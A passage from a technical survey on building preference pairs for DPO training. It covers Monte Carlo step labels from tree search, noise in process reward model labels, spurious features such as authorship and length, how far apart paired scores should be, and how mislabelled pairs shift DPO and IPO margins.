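Here $\alpha$ acts as the probability that the label is wrong. If the chosen step has three visits and the rejected step has one, $\alpha$ is 0.25. The plain DPO loss always falls as the margin $m$ grows, but this loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 1-\alpha$, so $m = \log(N_c/N_r)$, or about 1.1 in the example. Bradley–Terry gives the same margin for a three-to-one vote among annotators, so the formula in effect counts each visit as a vote.

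It also means that once the program has picked two siblings, their visit counts determine which one training favours, and their $Q$ values no longer matter. This is because exchanging the chosen and the rejected step turns $m$ into $-m$ and $\alpha$ into $1-\alpha$, which leaves the loss unchanged. If the step with the higher $Q$ has one visit and the other has three, training favours the step with the lower $Q$.

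Annotators can vote without seeing one another's choices, but the search selects each step to visit based on the results so far. Suppose two steps are equally good, but the first rollout succeeds for one and fails for the other. The selection rule then tends to visit the successful step next, so its higher visit count adds little information beyond that first rollout. Later visits produce new rollouts, which can correct an overestimate, but the step that failed may never be visited again. A correct step with a value of 0.6 fails its first rollout 40 per cent of the time, and can then stay at the bottom of the ranking.

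Visits also depend on $p(a \mid s)$, the probability the model already gives the step. A likely step can collect visits before any result supports it. Smoothing by visits then puts the most confidence in steps the model was already likely to take, when a correction should do the opposite. Xie, Goyal and colleagues do not report a run without the smoothing, so their results don't show whether it helped.

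A developer could instead give every sibling the same number of rollouts and calculate $\alpha$ from the successes. If all values are equally likely beforehand, a step with three successes in four has a 90 per cent chance of being better than a step with one in four, so $\alpha$ would be 0.10. For two in four against one in four, the chance is 74 per cent. These figures are too confident if the program has picked the pair as the extremes of a larger group, for the reason given above. Equal sampling also uses rollouts on obviously bad steps, which the selection rule is meant to avoid.

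### The model that completes the rollouts

Even with unlimited rollouts, a Monte Carlo value would measure how often one model reaches the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. In the example at the start, one of the eight rollouts from the wrong step "The second ball has the same chance, so multiply by 3/5" still reached the right answer, 3/10. The model may have noticed that the first ball was already out of the bag and corrected itself. A correct step can also get a low value when it leads to algebra that the model cannot finish.

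Process reward models, which score single steps, often learn from a yes-or-no version of the value, in which a step counts as right if any rollout succeeds. Under this rule the wrong branch above would count as right. If a model repairs a wrong step in one rollout out of ten, the rule accepts the step 57 per cent of the time with 8 rollouts and 81 per cent of the time with 16, so adding rollouts makes the error more likely. A right step from which the model succeeds in one rollout out of ten has the same value, so no number of rollouts can distinguish it from the wrong step.

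*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from this rule with human labels in the test set of PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked each step. Seven Qwen models completed the rollouts, and the labels agreed with the human ones on only 61.0 to 66.5 per cent of steps. A larger completing model did not help. Agreement was 63.1 per cent for a general model with 32 billion parameters and 65.5 per cent for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

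Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, had several models locate the first mistake in 3,400 solutions that people had already marked, using eight rollouts per step. On questions that a model rarely solved, it tended to place the first mistake too early, because it could not reach the answer even from correct steps. The stronger Qwen model also placed mistakes too late, mostly on questions that it usually solved, where it could repair an early mistake and still reach the answer. A Llama model's late placements were spread more evenly.

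Pairs of siblings are less fragile than yes-or-no labels because they use only the order of the values. A step that succeeds in 7 of 8 rollouts still ranks above one that succeeds in 1 of 8, even if that one success is a repair. The order becomes unreliable when repairs are nearly as common as ordinary successes. If a strong model succeeds 95 per cent of the time from the right step and 90 per cent of the time from the wrong one, eight rollouts from each put them in the right order only 43 per cent of the time, tie them 40 per cent of the time and invert them 17 per cent of the time. A right step that begins an unfamiliar method might even have a value of 0.3 while its wrong but easily repaired sibling has 0.5. In that case, more rollouts make the wrong label more likely.

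Researchers disagree about whether this dependence is a fault. Xie, Xu and colleagues argue that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues it. Chen and colleagues see an advantage in preferences from a model's own exploration, because these fit its abilities and expose the errors it tends to make. For DPO on a model's own samples, Chen and colleagues have a point, since a step that the model cannot yet build on will not help it answer the question. But training changes what the model can finish, so the values go out of date. A model that learns to avoid every method it is bad at will also get little practice in those methods.

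### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained reward models on step labels from different sources and tested them in two ways. In best-of-8 selection, the reward model picks one of eight solutions to each problem, and the score is the share of picks with the right final answer. In ProcessBench, the model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones.

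| Source of step labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | Error-finding F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, the researchers' own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Monte Carlo, the public Math-Shepherd set | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| LLM judge, 72 billion parameters | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Math-Shepherd came last on both tests, but the ranking of the other label sets reversed from one test to the other. The researchers' own Monte Carlo labels did best at selection and worst at finding errors, and the human labels did the opposite. However, the selection scores are only a point apart, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2, better than every reward model. The differences in error finding are much larger. The comparison between Monte Carlo and judge labels on that test is also fair, because both cover the same responses, whereas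 the human labels come from a different, smaller set of problems.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each test measures. Best-of-8 selection is scored only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed steps counts as a success. A Monte Carlo value likewise estimates the chance of a right final answer. People and judges instead assess the step itself, as the error-finding test requires.

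The reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels scored higher at error finding than the one trained on human labels on the easy problems of GSM8K, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2. On OlympiadBench its F1 was 19.4 against 50.7, and it recognised only 41.3 per cent of the sound solutions, against 87.3 per cent for the other model. One would expect this pattern if the completing model often cannot finish hard problems, but the human-labelled set also differs in other ways.

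All of these experiments trained reward models rather than a policy with DPO, so the ranking may not hold for DPO. The best-of-8 test, where Monte Carlo labels did well, is close to the goal of a developer who cares only about final answers. The error-finding test is a better guide if users will rely on the working. A pair of sibling steps requires less information than these labels provide, since only the order of the two steps matters.

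### Removing some of the noise

Most recent attempts to clean up Monte Carlo labels were also made for reward models, and only some of them apply to preference pairs.

The consensus filter of Zhang and colleagues keeps a response only if the LLM judge and the Monte Carlo values place the first error at the same step. About 40 per cent of the data passed the filter. A reward model trained on that data was far better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. It was about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels, so compared with using the judge alone, the filter mainly reduced the training data needed. A developer could filter preference pairs in a similar way by asking the judge to compare the two sibling steps and dropping the pair if the judge prefers the one with the lower Monte Carlo value.

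Xie, Xu and colleagues used an LLM judge to detect repairs. The judge read each successful rollout and looked for a later passage that explicitly corrected the step in question. If it found one, the rollout counted as a failure for that step. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human labels rose only to between 66.7 and 69.3 per cent. They then retrained the reward model in several stages, at each stage replacing a label with the model's own score wherever the two differed by more than a threshold.

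| Training labels | Error-finding F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| After removing repaired rollouts | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| After retraining in stages as well | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The best-of-8 accuracy looks less impressive beside two simple baselines. A single answer without a reward model scored 72.7, better than selection with the uncleaned labels, and a majority vote scored 75.8. The gain in finding errors is large, though. For example, one solution claimed that 481 is prime, although it is 13 × 37. The reward model trained on plain Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final one gave it 35.8.

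Removing repaired rollouts would work for sibling pairs without changes, because it acts before the program computes the values. In the example with the red balls, it would lower the wrong branch's value from 1/8 to 0/8. It would miss a silent repair, in which the model ignores its earlier mistake and calculates the probability afresh.

Ding and colleagues correct for the ability of the completing model without a judge. They divide a step's value by the model's success rate on the whole question and cap the result at 1. If a model solves a question 50 per cent of the time, a step with a value of 0.25 becomes 0.5, and one with 0.6 becomes 1. They apply these softer labels only to the few steps just before the first one from which every rollout fails, since that is where the model most often places an error too late. Using the corrected labels, with 197,000 samples, a reward model reached an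 error-finding F1 of 59.1, against 56.5 for human labels from PRM800K. (The paper's headline gain, from 19.9 to 59.1, starts from an untrained model that a prompt asks to find errors, so it does not measure the correction alone.)

This correction would do little for pairs, because siblings answer the same question and dividing both values by the same number cannot change their order. The cap can only create ties, for instance between 0.6 and 0.8 in the example. The researchers also chose to label steps only on questions that the model solves fairly often, where they found fewer errors, and that choice does carry over to pairs.

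Li and colleagues selected better examples instead of repairing labels. They scored each response by how evenly it mixes right and wrong steps and by the average value of the steps marked as right. A reward model trained on the top-scoring 10 per cent of their data performed as well as one trained on the full set. In an earlier trial, they compared subsets that each contained a quarter of the data. Responses with the lowest average values contained many wrong steps, but also many steps marked as right after only a few lucky rollouts. Mixed responses with more reliable labels worked better, although they contained slightly fewer wrong steps.

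Their analysis suggests why such lucky steps do damage. In an idealised model, with $q$ for the true chance that a step is right and $\eta$ for the chance that its label is wrong, the expected squared size of the gradient is proportional to

$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta$$

For a step that could go either way ($q = 0.5$), this equals 0.25 regardless of the noise. For a step that is plainly right or wrong, it is 0 with clean labels and $\eta$ with noisy ones, so label noise adds the most where there was nothing left to learn. The formula describes a reward model that classifies single steps, but pairs of equally good siblings waste training in a similar way.

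### From step-level pairs to reinforcement learning on trees

A developer can also skip the pairs and use the tree directly in reinforcement learning. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that answer questions using a search engine. Each node is a complete round consisting of reasoning, a tool call and its result. The program compares each rollout's final reward with the average in its tree, and the update makes the above-average rollouts more likely.

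Under a simplifying assumption, this comes close to DPO on step-level pairs. Suppose that every continuation from a node either wins, with probability $p$ and reward 1, or loses, with reward 0. Then both methods move the model in the direction

$$\nabla \log p - \nabla \log (1-p)$$

and differ only in the weight. For the tree method the weight is $p(1-p)$. For step-level DPO, in a version that leaves out the reference model, it is $\sigma\big(\beta\log(1-p) - \beta\log p\big)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the DPO weight only from 0.50 to 0.39, but cuts the tree weight from 0.25 to 0.01.

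Much of that difference comes from how the developer chooses the pairs. Two random continuations have different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$, so a developer who paired continuations at random would rarely get a pair from a node where the model almost always wins. Random pairing would therefore bring the factor $p(1-p)$ back into DPO. Searching for the highest and lowest values removes it again, because the program then takes a pair wherever it finds any difference.

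Small groups of siblings also cause problems in reinforcement learning. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and three rollouts per tree, training collapsed when the program compared rollouts only within their own tree. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the unreliable average of so few rollouts. With seven per tree, the same method scored 34.6 on questions that need several searches, against 31.4 for independent rollouts using a similar amount of computation. Adding a comparison with all the other rollouts for the same question prevented the collapse with the smaller trees, which then scored 36.8, against 31.8 for independent rollouts.

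Their program also picks at random which nodes to expand, mainly because a search that must wait for each result before continuing makes poor use of parallel hardware. As a side benefit, the number of rollouts from a branch does not depend on whether the first one succeeded.

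## Choosing which scored responses to pair

When a search pairs the highest-valued branch with the lowest, the resulting label can reflect sampling error in the values. Even when every score is correct, the choice of pairs matters because it determines which prompts the model learns from and how the chosen and rejected responses differ besides correctness.

### Prompts that yield no pairs

With a pass/fail checker, a prompt yields pairs only if at least one sampled response passes and at least one fails. If each of $n$ responses passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of this is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$.

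| Success rate | 8 samples | 30 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 26% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 79% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The pairs therefore come mostly from prompts of middling difficulty. Suppose the model solves a third of the prompts 5 per cent of the time, a third 50 per cent of the time and a third 95 per cent of the time. If the developer draws eight samples per prompt and takes one pair from every prompt that yields any, 60 per cent of the pairs come from the middle third. If the developer takes every possible pair, 72 per cent do, because each prompt in the middle third yields 14 pairs on average and each of the others yields 2.7.

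If correctness is all that matters, losing the easiest prompts does little harm because the model already solves them, but losing the hardest ones does more. Human comparisons can still cover the hardest prompts, because an annotator can say which of two failed attempts is better.

Easy prompts become a problem when a developer repeats the procedure, because the model improves and produces fewer failures to pair. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, from 0.8 to 1.3 for their last two rounds, hoping to get enough wrong solutions. A higher temperature produces more mistakes, but some are ones the model would rarely make at its usual setting.

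### One response in many pairs

On a hard prompt, often only one response is accepted. With a 5 per cent success rate and eight samples per prompt, this happens on 83 per cent of the prompts that yield any pairs. A developer who takes every possible pair then uses the accepted response seven times, once with each rejected response.

If the checker wrongly accepted a response that is used in seven pairs, all seven have a wrong chosen response. With the error rates used earlier (5 per cent false positives and 10 per cent false negatives), a third of the accepted responses are wrong when the model succeeds 10 per cent of the time. With 100 such prompts, one accepted response each and ten pairs per prompt, about 333 of the 1,000 pairs will have a wrong chosen response on average, the same number as if every pair used a different accepted response. But the standard deviation is 47 pairs instead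 of 15. This is the same relative spread as with 100 independent pairs, so the dataset contains less evidence than its size suggests.

Reusing a response can also cause problems when its score is right. If B had been the only accepted answer to the question about the red balls, its headings and long recap would have been on the preferred side of all seven comparisons. Across many prompts, such accidental preferences mostly cancel out, unless the same feature keeps appearing in accepted responses. On easy prompts, where a single response may be the only one rejected, its incidental features are on the rejected side of every pair.

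Using each response at most once would solve this, but it would tilt the set further towards middling difficulty. In the example above, 78 per cent of the pairs would come from the middle third. Taking only one pair per prompt also avoids reuse and tilts the set least, but it discards most of the samples, which take the most compute to produce.

### When authorship predicts the label

Some features do keep turning up on the same side. The formula that Curci and colleagues give for how well a spurious feature predicts the label has a short derivation. With $p_c$ and $p_r$ again for the feature's frequencies in chosen and rejected responses, an observer who bets on the response that has the feature, and guesses when both or neither do, is right with probability

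$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

With frequencies of 80 and 30 per cent, only the chosen response has the feature in 56 per cent of pairs, and both or neither have it in 38 per cent. The observer is right in all of the first group and half of the second, or 75 per cent of the time. (If the rejected responses have the feature more often, the observer bets the other way, so the general formula uses the absolute difference.)

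An average over the whole dataset can hide differences in formatting between two generators. If one uses bold type more often in mathematics and the other uses it more often in code, the differences may cancel out. A model can still learn a different shortcut for each subject, because it can easily tell a mathematics prompt from a programming prompt.

Authorship is such a feature when a developer adds human-written solutions to the chosen side, as Pang and colleagues did. The rejected responses all come from the model, so $p_r$ is 0 and the accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}p_c$. If the model produced four correct solutions, the human one appears in two of the problem's ten pairs, and authorship predicts the label 60 per cent of the time. This rises to 75 per cent if the model produced one correct solution, and to 100 per cent if it produced none. Authorship is therefore most predictive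 on the hardest problems, where the human solution was most needed.

The model can probably detect this clue too. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the human-written solutions alone, the probability of the chosen solutions barely increased. Most of those chosen solutions were presumably the model's own, so the two kinds of text seem to differ a good deal. Accuracy still rose a lot over their four rounds, so the clue did not prevent learning. A developer could avoid this side effect by using human solutions only for supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected responses.

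### The dispute over delta learning

In delta learning, the stronger of two models writes every chosen response, so authorship predicts the label perfectly. There is still good evidence that the method works. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. They used DPO to train it to prefer responses by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model over those by a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs gave 63.0. To make those pairs, GPT-4o had scored responses by much stronger models, at a cost of about $10,000. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the two kinds of data gave averages of 55.0 and 54.8.

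Geng and colleagues explain the result with a toy model in which a student and two teachers are directions in space, and a model is more accurate the closer its direction is to the true one. Let $a_0$, $a_c$ and $a_r$ be the cosines between the true direction and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher, and let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the three (scaled to length 1) that are perpendicular to the truth, in other words their errors. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers, and the student improves at first if

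$$(a_c - a_r)(1-a_0^2) - a_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

The term in angle brackets measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors. With a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.6 and 0.4, the first term is 0.072, so the student improves unless the overlap exceeds 0.09, even though both teachers are worse than the student. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero.

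But the same setup implies that training must stop in time. If the student keeps moving along the difference between the teachers, its cosine with the truth ends up at $a_c - a_r$ divided by the length of that difference. In the example, this is about 0.16 if the teachers' errors are unrelated, far below the student's starting value, and about 0.86 if both teachers err in the same direction and differ only in the size of their errors. So the argument depends on the two generators differing mainly in quality.

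In one experiment by Geng and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. The result is evidence, as they argue, that a model can improve beyond the quality of its training examples, but it also shows that DPO can greatly amplify a small, consistent difference in layout between paired responses.

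Curci and colleagues argue that this is a real problem for pairs from two fixed generators. They kept the prompts of an existing dataset, in which an LLM judge had ranked responses from many models, and replaced the responses with ones from fixed pairs of generators. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.80 points on four benchmarks after training on the original dataset, but lost an average of 0.14 points across five fixed pairs. For four other models, they also tried a mixture of nine generators, ranking the generators by their benchmark results instead of using a judge. The table gives the average change in points on seven benchmarks.

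| Model trained | Many generators, LLM judge | Nine generators, no judge | Fixed pairs, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +1.45 | +0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +2.00 | +0.82 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.54 | +0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The first and last columns differ in both the ranking method and the number of generators, and the middle column partly separates the two. Using more generators closed over a third of the gap for two models, about a sixth for the Qwen1.5 model and none for Mistral, so most of the difference probably comes from the judge's ranking or something else about the original responses.

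The training curves suggest that the models learned a shortcut. On fixed pairs, they learned to rank the chosen response above the rejected one far more accurately than on the judged data, yet their benchmark results were worse. Length can't be the whole explanation. The chosen response was longer 87 per cent of the time in the Gemma pairs, but only 48 and 44 per cent of the time in the two OLMo 2 pairs, and training on these also gave poor results. Layout and notation also differed between the two sides. Given one response from each side, a classifier using only eleven such features of answers to GSM8K problems scored the chosen one higher 83 per cent of the time for an OLMo 2 pair and 100 per cent for another pair of generators.

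Yet one result from Geng and colleagues does not fit this account well. When GPT-4o relabelled their best set of pairs, it preferred the larger model's response 80.5 per cent of the time. Authorship therefore predicted the label in 80.5 per cent of pairs instead of all of them, while the responses stayed the same. The average score hardly changed (62.9, against 63.4), so in that dataset, at least, labels that always favoured the larger model seem to have done no harm.

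Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair that worked best for Geng and colleagues, and their own results vary with the pair and with the model being trained. For instance, the pair of OLMo 2 models with 32 billion and 1 billion parameters raised Qwen2's score by 1.32 points and lowered the small OLMo 2 model's by 0.44. Most likely, the models in some fixed pairs differ mainly in quality and those in others mainly in habits. A developer can't tell which from their sizes, and would have to measure the differences or run a trial.

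### Both responses from one model

When both responses in a pair come from the same model, the model in training can't learn to tell them apart by their source. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with several others on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The trained models refused harmful requests most reliably when they had generated both responses themselves and a reward model had ranked them. Ranked responses from a pool of models came next. Results were worst when the chosen response came from a stronger model or an existing dataset and the rejected one came from the model in training.

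This ordering matches Curci and colleagues' result that a pool is better than a fixed pair, but it ranks a single model above both. The methods barely differed on general benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and common sense. In Curci and colleagues' experiments, however, the judged pool often brought its largest gains in following instructions, so the two studies may have measured different things.

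Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the mixed pairs. In separate runs, they matched the average lengths of the two sides, removed formatting marks, and kept only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt. None of these changes made a significant difference. Removing the features that a developer can identify may leave many others that the model can still use.

Sampling from one model removes differences between authors but not differences between responses that pass and responses that fail. The formula still applies, with $p_c$ and $p_r$ now the frequencies of a feature among passing and failing responses. If a model makes more mistakes when it omits units, writing units will predict the label. That habit may be worth learning, but other habits correlate with success without contributing to it.

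It is also unclear how much of the benefit of such pairs comes from correctness. In *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote both responses to each of 3,500 mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter one trained on the pairs. The larger model's average on mathematics benchmarks was about 71.1 before training. Pairs that preferred a right answer to a wrong one raised it to 73.0, the largest gain, and pairs of two wrong answers raised it to 71.9, the smallest. Pairs that preferred the wrong answer to the right one also raised the average.

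Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That is plausible for pairs whose answers are both right or both wrong, but it's hard to see why preferring wrong answers would teach better reasoning. The results differ by at most 1.1 points. Some of the gain may come simply from training on this kind of text, whichever response the label favours, and some may be chance.

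### Wrong answers tend to be longer

Length is the best documented feature that still differs between preferred and rejected responses when both are sampled from one model. For models trained to reason at length before answering, correct responses tend to be shorter, whereas people tend to prefer longer ones. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong responses to MATH problems averaged over 6,000 tokens and right ones under 3,000, for both of the models it tested. Part of that gap could come from difficulty, since hard problems tend to produce both longer responses and more errors. A preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt, so only the gap within a prompt matters here.

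*ShorterBetter* (2025) compared the lengths of right and wrong responses from two small models distilled from DeepSeek R1, which answered 150 competition and textbook problems ten times each. The analysis kept only problems with both right and wrong answers, the ones that would yield pairs. Wrong responses were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right ones for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7-billion-parameter model. The pattern is weaker in models that don't reason at length, according to *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025).

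An experiment in *Re²* (2026) suggests why. It cut wrong responses off at 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of their length and had models continue them. The more of the wrong response a model was given, the less often it recovered, and for most responses accuracy had already dropped significantly at 20 per cent. This suggests that a model often makes a mistake early, then writes thousands of tokens trying to correct it. The length would then be mostly a symptom of the error, and a model that learns to write less would not necessarily avoid the early mistake.

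Truncation adds to the length gap. Developers cap the number of tokens in a response, and a response that hits the cap before stating an answer fails the check. Suppose half of all responses are right and a tenth of all responses hit the cap. Then a fifth of the wrong responses are cut off and none of the right ones are, so someone who sees only whether each response in a pair is complete can identify the chosen one 60 per cent of the time. Some of the truncated responses would have reached the right answer with more room. Curci and colleagues discarded truncated responses for this reason, and Pang and colleagues dropped examples that overflowed the model's context. Discarding them removes the clue, but it also removes some of the hardest prompts and leaves the rest of the length gap, because *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses were longer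 in nearly all the models it examined, even well below the cap.

Training on a checker's pairs will therefore tend to make a reasoning model brief, while training on human comparisons tends to make a chat model wordy. Brevity saves computation, but the model may also learn to stop checking its work. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* found hedging words and markers such as "alternatively" and "however" more often in wrong responses, even after allowing for length. Pairs built from such responses would discourage these words on all problems, including those where a second look would have caught a mistake. The language-model annotator in Zhao and colleagues' backtracking experiment had a similar preference, for a different reason.

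### How large a score gap to choose

When scores are graded, the developer also has to decide how far apart the two responses' scores should be. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest works worse as the number of samples grows, even though it gives the clearest contrast.

They sampled 200 responses to each of a large set of chat prompts and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they computed the mean score $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, then selected seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. Seven responses form 21 possible pairs, and they trained each of four models separately on each type of pair. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the runs in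 which the highest-scoring response was the chosen one. In AlpacaEval 2, an LLM judge compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline's.

| Rejected response | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, Instruct | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
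| $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

A rejected response two standard deviations below the mean worked best for all four models, better than the lowest-scored response. Xiao and colleagues call this position crucial, which is a little strong. For the Llama Instruct model, anything from $\mu - 2\sigma$ to $\mu$ did about equally well, and for the Mistral Instruct model the lowest response came a close second. A very small score gap between the chosen and rejected responses was bad for all four models.

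For developers who can't generate 200 samples, Xiao and colleagues suggest rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random responses and choosing the highest-scoring of all the samples. They treat the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but if scores follow a normal distribution, it lies only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean on average. The method still worked, and results mostly improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200. Its success fits the table for the two Llama models, where $\mu - \sigma$ does nearly as well as $\mu - 2\sigma$.

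The lowest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. A response scored that low is probably either broken in some obvious way or badly misjudged by the reward model, and neither kind is much use for correcting the model's usual mistakes. Xiao and colleagues compared the losses for six sets of pairs and found that training on the highest- and lowest-scored responses produced the lowest loss but not the best results, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting.

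Studies that widen the gap by using a better generator reach a different conclusion. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairs from seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, with GPT-4o scoring the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap was about 0.55 and then levelled off. The score fell when responses from the 72-billion-parameter model were preferred to those from the 32-billion or 14-billion model. Both responses in these pairs were much better than the trained model could write, and both became less likely during training, so the model may have been unlearning good answers. Lee and colleagues found that a wider gap between generators made little difference to mathematics, the subject of the training data, but kept improving results in science and code.

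These results are compatible if the effect of the score gap depends on how the gap arises. A stronger generator improves the typical chosen response, whereas taking the lowest-scoring of 200 samples makes the rejected response less typical. The three studies don't show how a developer with a pass/fail checker should choose among failures, because all failures have the same score. By analogy, an ordinary wrong answer of typical length should make a better rejected response than a garbled or truncated one, but this has not been tested.

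## What mislabelled pairs do to the trained model

Some labels will be wrong however carefully a developer selects the pairs. The harm a wrong label does depends on the loss function and on whether other pairs contradict it.

### Where the margin settles

Suppose a model sees the same two responses many times during training. The first is the chosen one with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. With $m$ for the implicit margin in favour of the first, the average DPO loss is

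$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$, which gives

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 70 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, the margin settles at log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. There, the updates from labels favouring A and labels favouring B cancel out on average, so training on this pair has no further average effect.

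For an answer matcher's verdict on A and E, $p$ is 1 and the formula has no finite solution, just as *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) finds no finite gap in reward for a preference that is certain. The margin keeps growing, but ever more slowly, because the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks. If each training step raises the margin in proportion to this weight, getting from 0 to 6 takes about 18 times as many steps as getting from 0 to 3. The point at which the developer stops training, rather than the labels, therefore determines the final margin.

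This also weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin, which limits the drift only if the margin has a limit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits this diagnosis to Azar and colleagues. In their view, the separate reward model in the older method acted as a regulariser, and without it, DPO can produce a model that always gives the same response.

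A single human label can have the same effect, because $p$ is 1 for any pair that has only one label and that the model can tell apart from all the others. But people contradict one another on similar pairs, which keeps the margins smaller, whereas a deterministic checker is consistent even when it is wrong.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. It maximises the model's chance of winning a comparison against responses from a fixed model, minus the usual penalty for drift, and does not assume Bradley–Terry. For a single pair the loss becomes $(m - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the chosen response. When labels are split and a share $p$ of them favour one response, the average loss is lowest when that response's margin is $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$.

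| Share of labels for one response | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

According to the 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Azar and colleagues showed that DPO could overfit and IPO could avoid overfitting in a synthetic bandit problem, a repeated choice among a few options.

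*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO gives every pair the same target of 1/2, so training pushes too hard on pairs whose responses are close in quality and too little on pairs that are far apart. This is a drawback for graded preferences. It matters less for pass/fail labels, since all sound pairs then have the same gap, but tied pairs, which have no gap, also get the target of 1/2.

### How much a flipped pair weighs

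Suppose the model already favours the better response by a margin of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a gradient weight of $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.119, and a flipped pair has a weight of $\sigma(2)$, or 0.881. If 10 per cent of the pairs are flipped, the correct ones contribute 0.9 × 0.119 = 0.107 and the flipped ones contribute 0.1 × 0.881 = 0.088 in the opposite direction. The net weight is 0.019, compared with 0.119 for clean labels. At a margin of log 9, about 2.2, the two contributions cancel, which matches the formula for the settling margin.

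The same flips matter much less at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5 and flipping 10 per cent of the pairs reduces the overall push from 0.5 to 0.4. Random flips therefore become more disruptive as the model gets better at the task.

A margin of 2.2 still favours the right response, so the cancellation alone does not teach the model anything false. The risk is greater for skills that appear in few pairs. If 30 per cent of labels are flipped and only ten pairs exercise a skill, the wrong labels equal or outnumber the right ones about 15 per cent of the time.

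### Shared features and memorised pairs

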